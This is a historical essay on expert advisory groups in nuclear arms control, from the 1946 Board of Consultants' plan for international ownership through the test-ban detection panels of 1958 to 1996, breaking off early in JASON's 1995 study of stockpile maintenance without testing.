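The board members also had secret studies that other experts had finished or were well into. A committee of ten specialists was studying the technical side of inspection for the War Department, and the board said it would have been "very much slower" without the committee's help. A second group had described the possible peaceful uses of atomic energy. A third had sorted the Manhattan Project's secrets by how safely the government could release them. The board could hardly have finished in 52 days if it had needed to commission all this work itself.

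The board's access to information did not extend to the Soviet Union. It wrote that it could not reliably estimate how much American disclosures might speed up a rival's bomb, because it had no information on the rival's plans or progress.

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves opposed the appointment of this board and almost prevented it, proposing his own technical advisers instead. During the war he had kept each part of the Manhattan Project ignorant of the others, so he was one of the few people who knew about the whole project. He could then win arguments by pointing out that his opponents did not know the facts.

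From late 1945 Groves usually said that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. He based this partly on an Anglo-American effort to buy up the world's uranium, which he treated as a state secret, so few people could examine his reasoning. Bush and Conant had estimated in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules stifled their disagreement with Groves. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

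Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, although the United States had about seven at the end of that year.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that governments should bring a wide range of views, including those of technical experts, into decisions that secrecy would otherwise leave to a few people. The 1946 board's independence from Groves, who guarded the information, probably mattered as much as its access to that information. A board of Groves's advisers would also have had clearances, but it might well have adopted his assumptions.

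### Why inspection alone would not work

In 1946 the most common proposal was to outlaw atomic weapons and send inspectors to check that nobody was making them. The board also started with this idea but gave it up for reasons that build on one another.

Most of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make atomic bombs. A reactor that produces electricity can also produce plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. An inspector at a lawful plant would therefore have to work out what the owners intended to do with the plutonium.

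Suppose nations run 100 lawful plants, two of which secretly divert material. Suppose also that inspectors catch a cheating plant 90% of the time and wrongly accuse an honest one 5% of the time. On average, they will make 1.8 correct accusations and 4.9 false ones. Nearly three quarters of the accusations will be wrong, and an accused government can plausibly deny any of them.

More accurate inspection would take an enormous staff. The board cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, one type of uranium separation plant, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to read the instruments, question people of every rank, and keep track of where scientists worked. Companies would fear for their industrial secrets, and the board expected Americans to resent the inspections as much as anyone.

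A body that only inspected would also fall behind the science. The board wrote that "one cannot look intelligently for a factory" whose operating principle one has never heard of. Talented engineers would not want a career looking for other people's bad faith, and the board compared the likely recruits to the squads that had enforced Prohibition.

Rivalry between nations made the problems with inspection worse. Each inspection would call a nation's honesty into question, and a country that suspected its neighbors would have a reason to start a secret program of its own. The board unanimously found "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection alone.

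The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had consulted Groves, were about as pessimistic. They wrote that no realistic system of inspection was yet apparent and that even "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee". They wanted the government to keep looking for such a system, but to release no specialized technology until it found one. The board instead asked how to change the industry so that there would be less to inspect.

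### Why an international body should own the dangerous work

The board proposed transferring the dangerous activities from nations to a new UN agency, the Atomic Development Authority. The agency would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material, and nobody else could lawfully do any of this.

Inspectors would then no longer need to judge intentions. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner says it is for. In the invented example, inspectors could not accuse an honest national plant by mistake, because there would be none. They would still have to find hidden mines and plants, but the board thought that a program large enough to matter would involve too many conspicuous projects, from mining uranium to building bombs, to stay secret. If the Authority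 suspected a violation at a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court and ask for access.

Ownership also dealt with the staffing problem. Engineers who built and ran reactors could recognize a disguised one, and the work would attract better people. The Authority would also do research on atomic explosives so that it would be the first to learn of new dangers.

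The board accepted that no UN guard could prevent a country from seizing the Authority's plants on its own soil. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one country seized those within its borders, the others could take over theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

The board wanted the Authority to run only dangerous activities. It called an activity dangerous if that activity helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or bomb-grade uranium, and building the weapon.

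| Activity | Who could do it | The board's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The Authority only | Every bomb program needs it |
| Separating uranium, making plutonium | The Authority only | The product can go into a bomb |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority only | The Authority has to know about new dangers first |
| Power reactors with "denatured" fuel | Nations and companies, under license | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
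| Small research reactors with "denatured" fuel | Nations and companies, under license | They hold and produce too little material |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Nations and companies | They pose no weapons risk |

Two of these rows depend on denaturing, an idea that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Oppenheimer. The Authority would mix its fuel with another isotope, a variant of the same element, to make the fuel useless as an explosive but still usable in a reactor. Countries could then lease the fuel and generate their own power, which the board estimated might make up about half of all atomic power. Without denaturing, the Authority would have had to run nearly every power reactor in the world or accept that the countries leasing its fuel held bomb material.

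The board warned that a country could remove the added isotope with a complex plant and considerable skill, and that new discoveries might make denatured material usable in bombs. It proposed that the Authority keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous.

### Giving up a monopoly in stages

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the plan required it to give them up eventually. The board distinguished between steps that had to come in a certain order for the plan to work and steps whose order governments could negotiate. The Authority had to survey and take control of uranium and thorium first, because all its other controls depended on that. The steps open to negotiation included the handover of American bombs, plants and laboratories. The plan didn't require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

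Acheson's committee read a first draft about ten days before the end and sent the board back to work on it twice. It insisted on a step-by-step approach, according to Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress. The committee's letter to Byrnes describes four points at which the United States would release information:

1. During the UN talks, delegates would get enough theory to judge whether the plan could work.
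2. When the Authority came into existence, it would get most of the remaining science.
3. Before it began industrial production, it would get the engineering know-how.
4. Only when it took over research on explosives would it learn how to build a bomb.

The committee also estimated how much the first release of information could speed up a country's bomb program. A country with the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a bomb in five years might save as much as a year. The information would make little difference to a slower program.

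To see what the first release would involve, the board went through the list of secrets that the earlier group of scientists had sorted into three classes. Much of what delegates needed was already public or in the first class, which the scientists wanted to release immediately. The rest made up about a third of the second class, which they wanted to release eventually. Delegates needed nothing from the third class, which the scientists wanted to keep secret unless effective international control existed. The board could therefore tell officials which secrets they would have to release for the talks, whereas the Joint Chiefs had offered only the general rule that safeguards should come first.

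### From a list of options to one published plan

At first, the board's members thought that the most they could do was to "suggest various alternative proposals" and describe the strengths and limits of each. As they studied the facts, they decided to recommend a plan. They expected the plan to arouse skepticism and wrote, "It did among us, but thought and discussion have converted us."

In Pielke's terms, the board had openly moved from honest broker to advocate. As a result, officials got one detailed plan and a long case against one alternative, inspection alone. A negotiator who could not win support for international ownership had no second-best plan to fall back on. The board asked skeptics to name the alternatives and said it had found "no tolerable answer".

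The board's members believed that others would reach the same conclusion if they went through the same process. This is a weak point, because few people could do so. Weeks of full-time study with secret files and a famous teacher had persuaded the board, but the officials who would have to accept the plan, above all those in Moscow, would get only the text.

Byrnes published that text, which had already leaked, and the Government Printing Office sold copies for 20 cents. In his foreword, he called it a basis for public discussion, not a statement of policy. The board told readers that it had left out some of the facts it had used, for security reasons, but that the rest were "a sufficient basis for a useful appraisal". Readers could not check this, but they had the word of Acheson's committee, which had endorsed the plan as a framework and included Bush, Conant and Groves, who knew the secrets.

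The report's reliance on denaturing was a technical mistake that survived two rounds of review by people with full clearance. Public criticism exposed it within weeks of publication. Other scientists attacked denaturing as impractical, and by 10 April the New York Times was reporting doubts about it. Groves joined the critics, although he had signed the letter recommending the report. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea highly speculative, say that history has not borne it out, and think the planners could plausibly have known this at the time.

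The board's other technical assumption held a little longer. The board had relied on geologists who believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only in special conditions, which meant the Authority would have relatively few places to watch. It had wanted its assumptions to hold for "the next decade or two". By the 1950s, however, prospectors had found much more uranium, and controlling the world's mines was no longer workable, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a Los Alamos retrospective.

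### Baruch's changes and the Soviet answer

On 17 March, the day Acheson's committee sent the report to Byrnes, President Truman asked the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the UN talks. Baruch was 75 and popular with Congress. He refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan and feared that the published report would limit his freedom. Publishing the report therefore lost the board some goodwill with the one person who had to use its work. He brought in his own advisers, who knew little about atomic energy. The scientists who supported the report were unprepared for his appointment and had no effective response.

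The plan that Baruch presented on 14 June kept the idea of an Authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes enforcement as his one major change. Zaidi and Dafoe find others, including a smaller role for the Authority in mining and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable.

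Critics pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a country broke the treaty and began making bombs, the others could act against it whatever the Security Council decided. By insisting in public that the veto be removed for violations, Baruch made it hard for himself to compromise and gave the Soviets an easy reason to object.

The early survey of raw materials was a more serious problem. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both at once. Baruch was not solely to blame, because the board had also made the survey the Authority's first job and left the handover of American plants and bombs to later bargaining.

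Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then introduce measures to check compliance later. The veto would stay. Neither government moved far from its opening position. At the end of December the UN commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The talks continued without result until the UN suspended them in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

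### Good advice or naive advice

One reading is that the diplomats failed after the board had done its job, which was to give the American delegate a workable proposal. The board produced the most detailed proposal anybody in the United States had written, and Baruch built his plan on its work. It said it had not tried to settle how to win other countries' agreement. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were "cautiously interested" in the original report before they rejected Baruch's version, and describes the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, as a weaker form of the proposed Authority.

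There is also good evidence that no proposal would have worked. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside", according to the Department of Energy. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as a threat, many American leaders wanted to keep the bomb, and relations were getting worse while the board was still writing. In February, news of Soviet atomic spying broke and Kennan sent his telegram arguing against cooperation with Moscow.

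The other reading is that the board was politically naive. Wu faults the United States for "excessive" reliance on a technical plan and for paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. The board treated the timing of the American handover as a separate matter that might decide whether governments accepted the plan but would "not affect its operability". Yet the order of the steps was one of the main disagreements between the two sides, and the plan could not operate without Soviet agreement.

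The board also left out enforcement. The Department of Energy says this was deliberate, because the planners did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already noted that sanctions were as vital as inspection and that the veto would probably block them at the UN. The omission left Baruch to address enforcement with less expert help.

The board's reassurances to Americans may also have done some harm. It wrote that if the plan collapsed during the transition, the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position" in atomic weapons. The sentence was meant for Congress and the public, but the report was sold openly for 20 cents, so people in Moscow could read it too.

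Still, the board expected governments to cheat, bribe inspectors and seize plants, and it planned for each of these, so "naive" is too broad a word for its members. They understood well how rivalry could threaten a system already in operation, but spent much less effort on why a government without the bomb would join one. A member who knew the Soviet Union might have pressed this question, though Byrnes's terms of reference covered only what would protect the United States.

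In January 1948 Oppenheimer wrote that the Soviet refusal to cooperate was "a most essential part of a true answer", but that Americans still had to ask why they had failed. He thought the government should have approached Soviet leaders directly at the highest level instead of relying on the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that experts should have a central role in drafting policy, but must also learn the politics and find allies. Oppenheimer's influence on policy in 1946 ended with the report, partly because he had made a bad impression on Truman.

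### What can be learned from one case

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how people formed their beliefs and made decisions, and giving less weight to how the episode ended. This advice is especially useful for judging the board. If Stalin would have rejected any plan, we can learn almost nothing about the report's quality from the failure of the talks, because they would have failed however good the report was.

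The 1946 board shows that five people, four of them from outside nuclear physics, can design a detailed control regime in under two months and agree on it unanimously. The members worked full time, had nearly complete access to their own government's secrets, and could use technical studies by other experts. One success doesn't show which of these conditions a board could do without. It also doesn't show that unanimous conclusions are more likely to be right, since all five members accepted denaturing.

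## Expert groups on a nuclear test ban, 1958 to 1996

Between 1958 and 1996, a series of expert groups studied whether countries could verify a ban on nuclear tests. Later groups checked the work of earlier ones, often with some of the same members. The Board of Consultants, by contrast, had dissolved after a single report, so no second study checked its estimates.

Public pressure for a ban grew after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew. Tests in the atmosphere are fairly easy to detect, because their debris drifts across borders. On 19 September 1957, however, the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground test from which no debris escaped. It had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. From far away, the only sign of such a test is a faint tremor, and about ten earthquakes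 a day produce signals of similar size.

### The Bethe panel

In January 1958, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that nuclear testing was reducing support for the United States abroad. President Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, offered a study and appointed the first expert group, a panel that worked in secret under the physicist Hans Bethe. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based partly on interviews with participants, lists 11 members, all of whom worked on developing nuclear weapons or detecting tests. None was a seismologist, although the panel could consult some, and the State Department sent only a junior observer.

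The panel examined how a ban would affect American and Soviet weapons programs and how well other countries could detect violations. It reported within about three months. Its main technical finding, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, was that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground tests down to one or two kilotons. The panel also thought that a ban would help the United States, because further testing would let the Soviet Union catch up. By Bethe's account, most members had begun as skeptics.

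The panel based all its conclusions about underground tests on Rainier, a test not designed to study detection. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that built American nuclear weapons, first announced that no station more than 250 miles away had detected the test. After scientists protested, it changed the figure to about 2,300 miles because of a recording in Alaska. But that recording contained many other signals of similar size from the same day, so an analyst who did not know when to look might have missed the test. The panel also paid little attention to how a country might hide a test.

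No network could detect every test, so someone had to decide how large a missed test the United States could accept. Neither the panel nor the government did. When Bethe presented the panel's findings, the National Security Council spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection. In public, experts gave very different estimates of how many stations the Soviet Union would need. One professor told a Senate committee that ten would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press warned that even a hundred might miss some tests of two kilotons or more. Jacobson and Stein attribute much of this spread to the lack of an agreed threshold, which led experts to base their estimates on different ones.

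### Seven weeks in Geneva

In April 1958 Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists from both sides jointly study the problem, and Khrushchev accepted in May. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans meant only to find out whether one was possible. The State Department had drafted Eisenhower's letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government had no agreed plan for what to do if Khrushchev accepted.

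The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four communist countries. The United States chose its three delegates to balance views on a test ban. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes Ernest Lawrence as an opponent of a ban, Robert Bacher as a moderate supporter, and James Fisk, the chairman, as "neutral". The head of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller, the best-known opponent, but withdrew the suggestion when others resisted. The balance didn't last, because Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference and went home.

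Dulles told reporters that the experts had a "purely scientific technical job" and that he expected no need for political guidance. But Jacobson and Stein take the careful balancing of the delegates' opinions about a ban as a sign that officials knew the work would call for personal judgment. The Soviet government did not separate the technical work from politics. Its delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, who never spoke in the formal sessions but, in the participants' view, did much to determine the Eastern position.

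The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect most tests in the air and the sea. Tests deep underground were harder. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground first moves up at every distant station. In an earthquake, the rock slips along a fault, which pushes it in some directions and pulls it in others, so the ground first moves down at some stations. A clear first movement downward therefore identifies an earthquake. The Western scientists wanted five stations to record a clear first movement from each event, and this rule largely determined how close together the stations had to be.

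The conference discussed three networks of "control posts", which were to be staffed monitoring stations:

| Proposal | Control posts | Expected performance underground |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 | By a Western estimate, would identify 5% of 1-kiloton tests, 50% of 5-kiloton tests and 90% of 20-kiloton tests |
| American | About 650 | Would identify 90% of 1-kiloton tests |
| British | 160–170 on land, plus about 10 ships | Would recognize 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton test, but few as strong as a 1-kiloton test |

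Fisk suggested a report that listed all three networks with their strengths and limits, which would have been an options assessment. The Soviet chairman, Yevgeny Fedorov, would accept only a report with a single system. Fisk then asked Washington whether the British network was an acceptable risk, but got no answer. On 11 August the two sides agreed to recommend a version of the British network. As in 1946, the result was one plan instead of a list of options, though for different reasons.

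The experts expected 20 to 100 earthquakes a year to be as strong as a five-kiloton test and to remain suspicious enough that inspectors would have to visit the sites. The West wanted any suspicious event to trigger a visit, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The report said only that the control organization "can send an inspection group", which each government could interpret as it liked.

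*Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* is an account by Herbert Scoville, who sat on the Bethe panel and advised the American delegation. Many of the Americans arrived suspecting that the Soviets wanted a ban they could evade. Scoville changed his mind, partly because the Soviets kept pressing for a network that could detect very small tests. They also gave way on three sensitive points: foreign observers on flights collecting air samples, 15 to 20 staffed posts on Soviet soil, and the principle of inspection. Scoville thought the network would deter secret tests above one kiloton, provided that inspectors could also visit the sites of some weaker events, chosen at random.

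The experts concluded in their final communiqué that a "workable and effective" control system was technically feasible, "with certain capabilities and limitations". The next day Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October. Many of the Western scientists had apparently not realized at the outset that diplomats would negotiate from their figures. For the next three years, negotiators used the experts' figure of 170 to 180 control posts as their starting point.

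### Two more underground tests

Before the talks opened, the three nuclear powers rushed through more tests. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, included two underground explosions, of 5 and 19 kilotons, that gave seismologists good enough data to check the Geneva report.

The seismologists found that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. The seven stations they had relied on tended to give unusually high readings, and they had left out three others in the same area that recorded nothing. They lowered Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06, on a scale where each whole step means ground movement ten times as large. A weaker signal makes detection harder because weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so more earthquakes resemble a bomb of a given size. The seismologists also concluded that the first movement had to be three times as strong as the background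 noise, rather than twice, before an analyst could trust its direction.

Both changes look small. The correction to Rainier's magnitude was less than half the stated margin of error, and the scientists who first briefed the diplomats thought the new results lay within experimental error. But after further analysis in Washington, officials expected at least ten times as many unidentified earthquakes as before, and thought the Geneva network would reach its promised 90% only at about 20 kilotons instead of five.

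The United States presented the data on 5 January 1959 without proposing what to do about it. Jacobson and Stein suggest that the agencies could have agreed only on changes so large that proposing them might have ended the negotiations. Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, refused to reopen the 1958 report. The diplomats had adopted four treaty articles in their first 28 meetings but adopted none in the next 43.

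Another problem was still secret. After the Geneva conference, Teller had asked scientists at his laboratory and at the research organization RAND to look for ways to evade the network. The RAND physicist Albert Latter calculated that if a bomb exploded in a very large underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being crushed. Much less of the energy would then turn into seismic waves, and the signal might shrink by a factor of as much as 300. Bethe had told the conference that cavities would not muffle a test. Latter found no mistake in Bethe's calculation, but it didn't apply to cavities this large.

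The government did not release Latter's theory, known as decoupling, until December 1959. Critics of a ban who knew of the theory were more worried about the cavities than about the Hardtack data, but they were not allowed to say so in public. For most of that year they argued from the Hardtack data instead, and supporters of a ban had no chance to answer the objection about cavities.

### The Berkner panel

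Killian had already appointed another panel, under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, to find out whether the Geneva network could regain its promised performance. Its 14 members included eight geophysicists and Bethe. In its report of March 1959, the panel recommended increasing the seismometers at each post from 10 to 100, to make the first movement easier to distinguish from the noise. It also proposed adding unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions, so that the network could identify 98% of one-kiloton events. The panel was less alarmed than Latter about decoupling, and thought a cavity could probably make a test look about ten times smaller.

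The panel's advice on research had the most lasting effect. The United States had been spending about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology, and the panel outlined a program of about $18 million a year, plus money for experimental explosions. The government funded the seismology at about that level. The program installed standard instruments at about 125 stations around the world, and their records later helped geologists establish the theory of plate tectonics. But by the time most of the results came in, the negotiations had stalled.

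### The deadlock of late 1959

The Soviet government finally agreed to discuss the new data, and the scientists met again in Geneva in November and December 1959. Fisk and Fedorov again led the two main delegations. The Americans had instructions to update the 1958 estimates using the new data, while Fedorov had come to defend those estimates.

The American and Soviet experts disagreed about the instruments, the theory and the arithmetic. The Soviets objected that the American seismographs did not match the type specified in the 1958 report. Fisk replied that no existing instrument did. Bethe, who supported a test ban, and Latter, who opposed one, presented the decoupling theory together, and both defended it. Fedorov's colleagues answered that a large cavity would make little difference or might even strengthen the signal. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviets later accepted the theory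 but doubted that it would work in practice.

The argument over numbers was mainly about which recordings to count. Seismic waves bend as they travel through the Earth, so stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers from an explosion receive weak signals. The Soviets wanted to leave out this "shadow zone" and two Californian stations with low readings. The Americans said that throwing out valid data because it was low would distort the average. From these choices each side derived a formula for the magnitude *M* produced by a test of *Y* kilotons. Barth gives both:

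- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The table applies these formulas to three sizes of test. The last two columns use formulas that seismologists published in 1981 and 1992, after decades of underground testing.

| Yield | American, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Later result for Nevada | Later result for the main Soviet site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
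| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

The two sides nearly agreed about 20-kiloton tests, for which they had a good example, but disagreed most about one-kiloton tests, where they had to extrapolate beyond the best data. At that size, the Soviet formula gave ground movement about three and a half times as large as the American formula did. The Americans therefore expected 25,000 earthquakes a year to be stronger than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets, in their final report, expected 3,000.

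Magnitude scales have changed since 1959, so the comparison with later results is rough. It suggests that the correct values for small tests in Nevada were about halfway between those given by the two formulas. Unexpectedly, tests at the main Soviet site, which has different rock, produced much stronger signals. All the nuclear data in 1959 came from one kind of rock in Nevada, so no analysis of the averages could have revealed this.

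The talks ended without a joint conclusion. The scientists' report had one annex listing agreed technical improvements and three others giving the Soviet, British and American views. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was wise. The records contain no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the American terms of reference contained no instruction to emphasize disagreement. With so few data, scientists could defend very different conclusions without obviously breaking the rules of their field. In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

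### Did the experts agree too early?

Critics at the time, including Teller, thought the 1958 conference had promised too much. Jacobson and Stein ask how happy anyone should be with a document that stated matters in fixed terms on so little evidence. The report was harder to correct than a scientific paper because it was an agreed international document that had become the basis of a treaty, and changing it looked like bad faith to the other side. The conference had been more careful about high-altitude tests, for which it had no experimental data and recommended no detection system. For underground tests, it recommended 170 posts although it had data from only one explosion.

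Richards and Zavales reach a very different conclusion. They compare the proposed network with ones that seismologists later built, and estimate that it could have monitored the world down to about magnitude 3, roughly ten times better than the stated aim of about magnitude 4. They are especially critical of the pessimistic estimates of 1959. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number in those two countries was about zero.

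If the experts had waited six months for the Hardtack data, they would have replaced an estimate that was too high with one that was much further off. Romney, a seismologist, sat on the Berkner panel, so the mistake did not come from leaving specialists out.

But the network's performance depended on a method that the 1958 experts did not have, so Richards and Zavales do not show that those experts knew how to tell explosions from earthquakes. First movements turned out to be a very unreliable guide, because the start of a signal often disappears in the noise. In the early 1960s seismologists found a better test. Explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do, relative to the waves that each sends through the Earth's interior. The Geneva network would have recorded the signals needed for this test. Later researchers could identify 90% of events above magnitude 4.5 as earthquakes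 because those events were too deep or too far out at sea to be bombs, and could sort the rest by comparing the two kinds of wave.

Decoupling also proved less of a threat than Latter's figure suggested. Experiments in 1960 supported the theory but found a smaller reduction. An American project to test decoupling with a nuclear explosion planned to spend $3.2 million and a year on a cavity for a bomb with a yield of only 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not started on the cavity. A country trying to cheat would have had to do such work in secret.

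The 1958 report would have been less fragile if it had given a range for each estimate and listed the new measurements that should lead to a review. The diplomats accepted part of this idea in March 1959, when they agreed that the parties would review the control system two years after the treaty took effect. By then the argument over the first revision had held up the talks for more than two months.

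### The Group of Scientific Experts

A slower approach grew out of the wider disarmament talks that began in Geneva in 1962. Eight countries outside the two alliances took part, and in April they proposed building on existing national observation stations, with an international commission of scientists to examine the data. Sweden supplied much of the technical knowledge. The proposal left unclear whether inspections would be compulsory. An earlier draft had been clearer, but the eight made the text vague so that neither side would reject it, and then declined to explain what it meant.

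In 1976, following another Swedish initiative, the Geneva disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked for two decades. Governments named its members, and it could draw on seismologists from both alliances and neutral countries. The group was to design a system for exchanging seismic data. Under its mandate, governments would judge whether such a system was good enough to verify a ban, the question that had caused much trouble in 1958 and 1959.

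The group then tried out its designs in three international trials:

1. In 1984, stations in several dozen countries sent in basic measurements, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was, over the network that weather services use.
2. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings of the ground's movement, which experimental data centers analyzed.
3. In 1995 a third trial began with continuous data from a main set of stations and a prototype international data center near Washington. It was still running while diplomats negotiated the treaty.

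In 1958 the experts had calculated how a network should perform. The new group could see where real stations failed, how long the data took to arrive and how often analysts in different countries disagreed about the same event. It could correct these problems before any government based a treaty on the results.

Negotiations on a complete ban resumed in January 1994 and produced a treaty text in 1996. The treaty's seismic network closely follows the design of the third trial. Fifty primary stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations send it on request. The total of 170 happens to match the Geneva proposal. According to Richards and Zavales, the 50 primary stations alone should detect more than the experts of 1960 had expected from all 170. The primary stations can locate events in Eurasia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25.

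Patience was only one reason the group succeeded. It could also draw on decades of research and data from more than 1,500 underground tests. The Cold War had ended, and Moscow had become much more open to foreign monitoring. The group's work did not persuade every government. The treaty still lacks the ratifications it needs to take effect, and American experts reviewed the subject again in 1995, 2002 and 2012.

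For most of the group's 20 years, governments were not seriously negotiating a ban, and the group used the time to prepare. When the politics changed, diplomats had a working system to copy. Governments facing an urgent decision could hardly wait that long for advice. The scientists of 1958 were given seven weeks because nobody had done this work in advance.

### What the sequence adds

With a single board, it is hard to separate the quality of the advice from the people who gave it. The two Geneva meetings allow a better comparison because Fisk and Fedorov led their delegations both times, many of their colleagues returned, and the subject was the same. They reached agreement in seven weeks in 1958 but couldn't agree on how to take an average in 1959. The members' skill or goodwill can't explain the change. The Soviets had been willing to make concessions in the first meeting to get a report,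 which they then wanted to protect in the second. The comparison is imperfect because the new data and the decoupling theory had also made the problem harder.

Comparing the groups over time also shows the direction of their errors. Their estimates of how well a ban could be verified were sometimes too optimistic and sometimes too pessimistic, and every group was more confident about small underground tests than its evidence allowed. Someone who looked only at August 1958 to January 1959 would conclude that experts are too optimistic about verification, while someone who looked only at 1959 and the 1970s would conclude the opposite.

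These five groups were not independent of one another, however. Bethe chaired the first panel, advised at the 1958 conference, sat on the Berkner panel and argued for decoupling in 1959. Romney helped to interpret the data at several stages. Each group inherited figures and assumptions from the one before, so their mistakes were correlated, much as the mistakes of board members who read the same briefing are. Only measurements from new places, above all from tests outside Nevada, exposed what they had all missed.

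## Boards that worked in secret, in public or both

Besides detection, a nuclear test ban raised the question of whether the United States could keep its weapons working without exploding any. Anyone with a seismometer can collect data relevant to detection, but only people with clearances knew which American warheads had developed faults and how engineers had fixed them, so the boards that studied this second question worked partly in secret. Two other boards are useful comparisons: an international group on biological weapons that published its findings at length, and a US commission on AI that met in private until a court intervened.

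### JASON's study of nuclear testing

In 1992 Congress suspended nuclear testing. It allowed at most 15 more tests before September 1996, when all testing would end if other countries had stopped too. In spring 1993 the weapons laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15. She had no background in nuclear weapons and wanted to hear more before deciding.

Four outsiders joined the laboratory directors at a meeting to inform Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary about proposed nuclear tests. One, the physicist Frank von Hippel, received a clearance just for it. Von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, recalls that he and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert, doubted the technical case for the tests. The physicist Sidney Drell and the former defense secretary James Schlesinger favored testing for political reasons. O'Leary decided against the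 tests, and President Clinton backed her over his secretaries of state and defense.

That left open what a permanent treaty should allow. The administration wanted to exempt "hydronuclear" tests, which release no more nuclear energy than about four pounds of TNT, and the Pentagon proposed allowing blasts of up to 500 tons for another decade. The Energy Department asked JASON how much tests of each size would add to confidence in the weapons.

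JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. In 1995 it had about 50 members and did most of its work in a summer session of six or seven weeks, according to *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing* (Garwin, 1995). Garwin was one of the study's 14 authors. Its chair, Drell, recruited four veterans of the weapons laboratories as full members, three of them bomb designers.

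The group reviewed the history of each weapon type the United States planned to keep. It looked for signs of aging and checked the "performance margin" of the primary, the fission bomb that sets off the rest of the weapon. The margin is the gap between the lowest yield engineers expect from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needs.

Past faults were among the best arguments for testing. Senator Jon Kyl cited an estimate from the Livermore laboratory that a third of the designs deployed between 1958 and 1987 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. JASON's members could examine such problems in the weapons that were staying in service, and they concluded that most had come from incomplete or inadequate design work, partly because designers had known less and had weaker computers, and that the laboratories had since corrected them. If so, the old faults were poor evidence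 that a well-designed weapon would need tests as it aged. A board without clearances could not have examined the cases this argument depends on.

Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995), in *Nuclear Testing*, the study's public summary, judged each kind of experiment separately:

| Experiment | Nuclear yield | JASON's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Subcritical, with no self-sustaining chain reaction | Effectively none | Useful, and a treaty should allow it |
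| Hydronuclear | Under 4 pounds of TNT | No persuasive case that it would detect small changes in margins |
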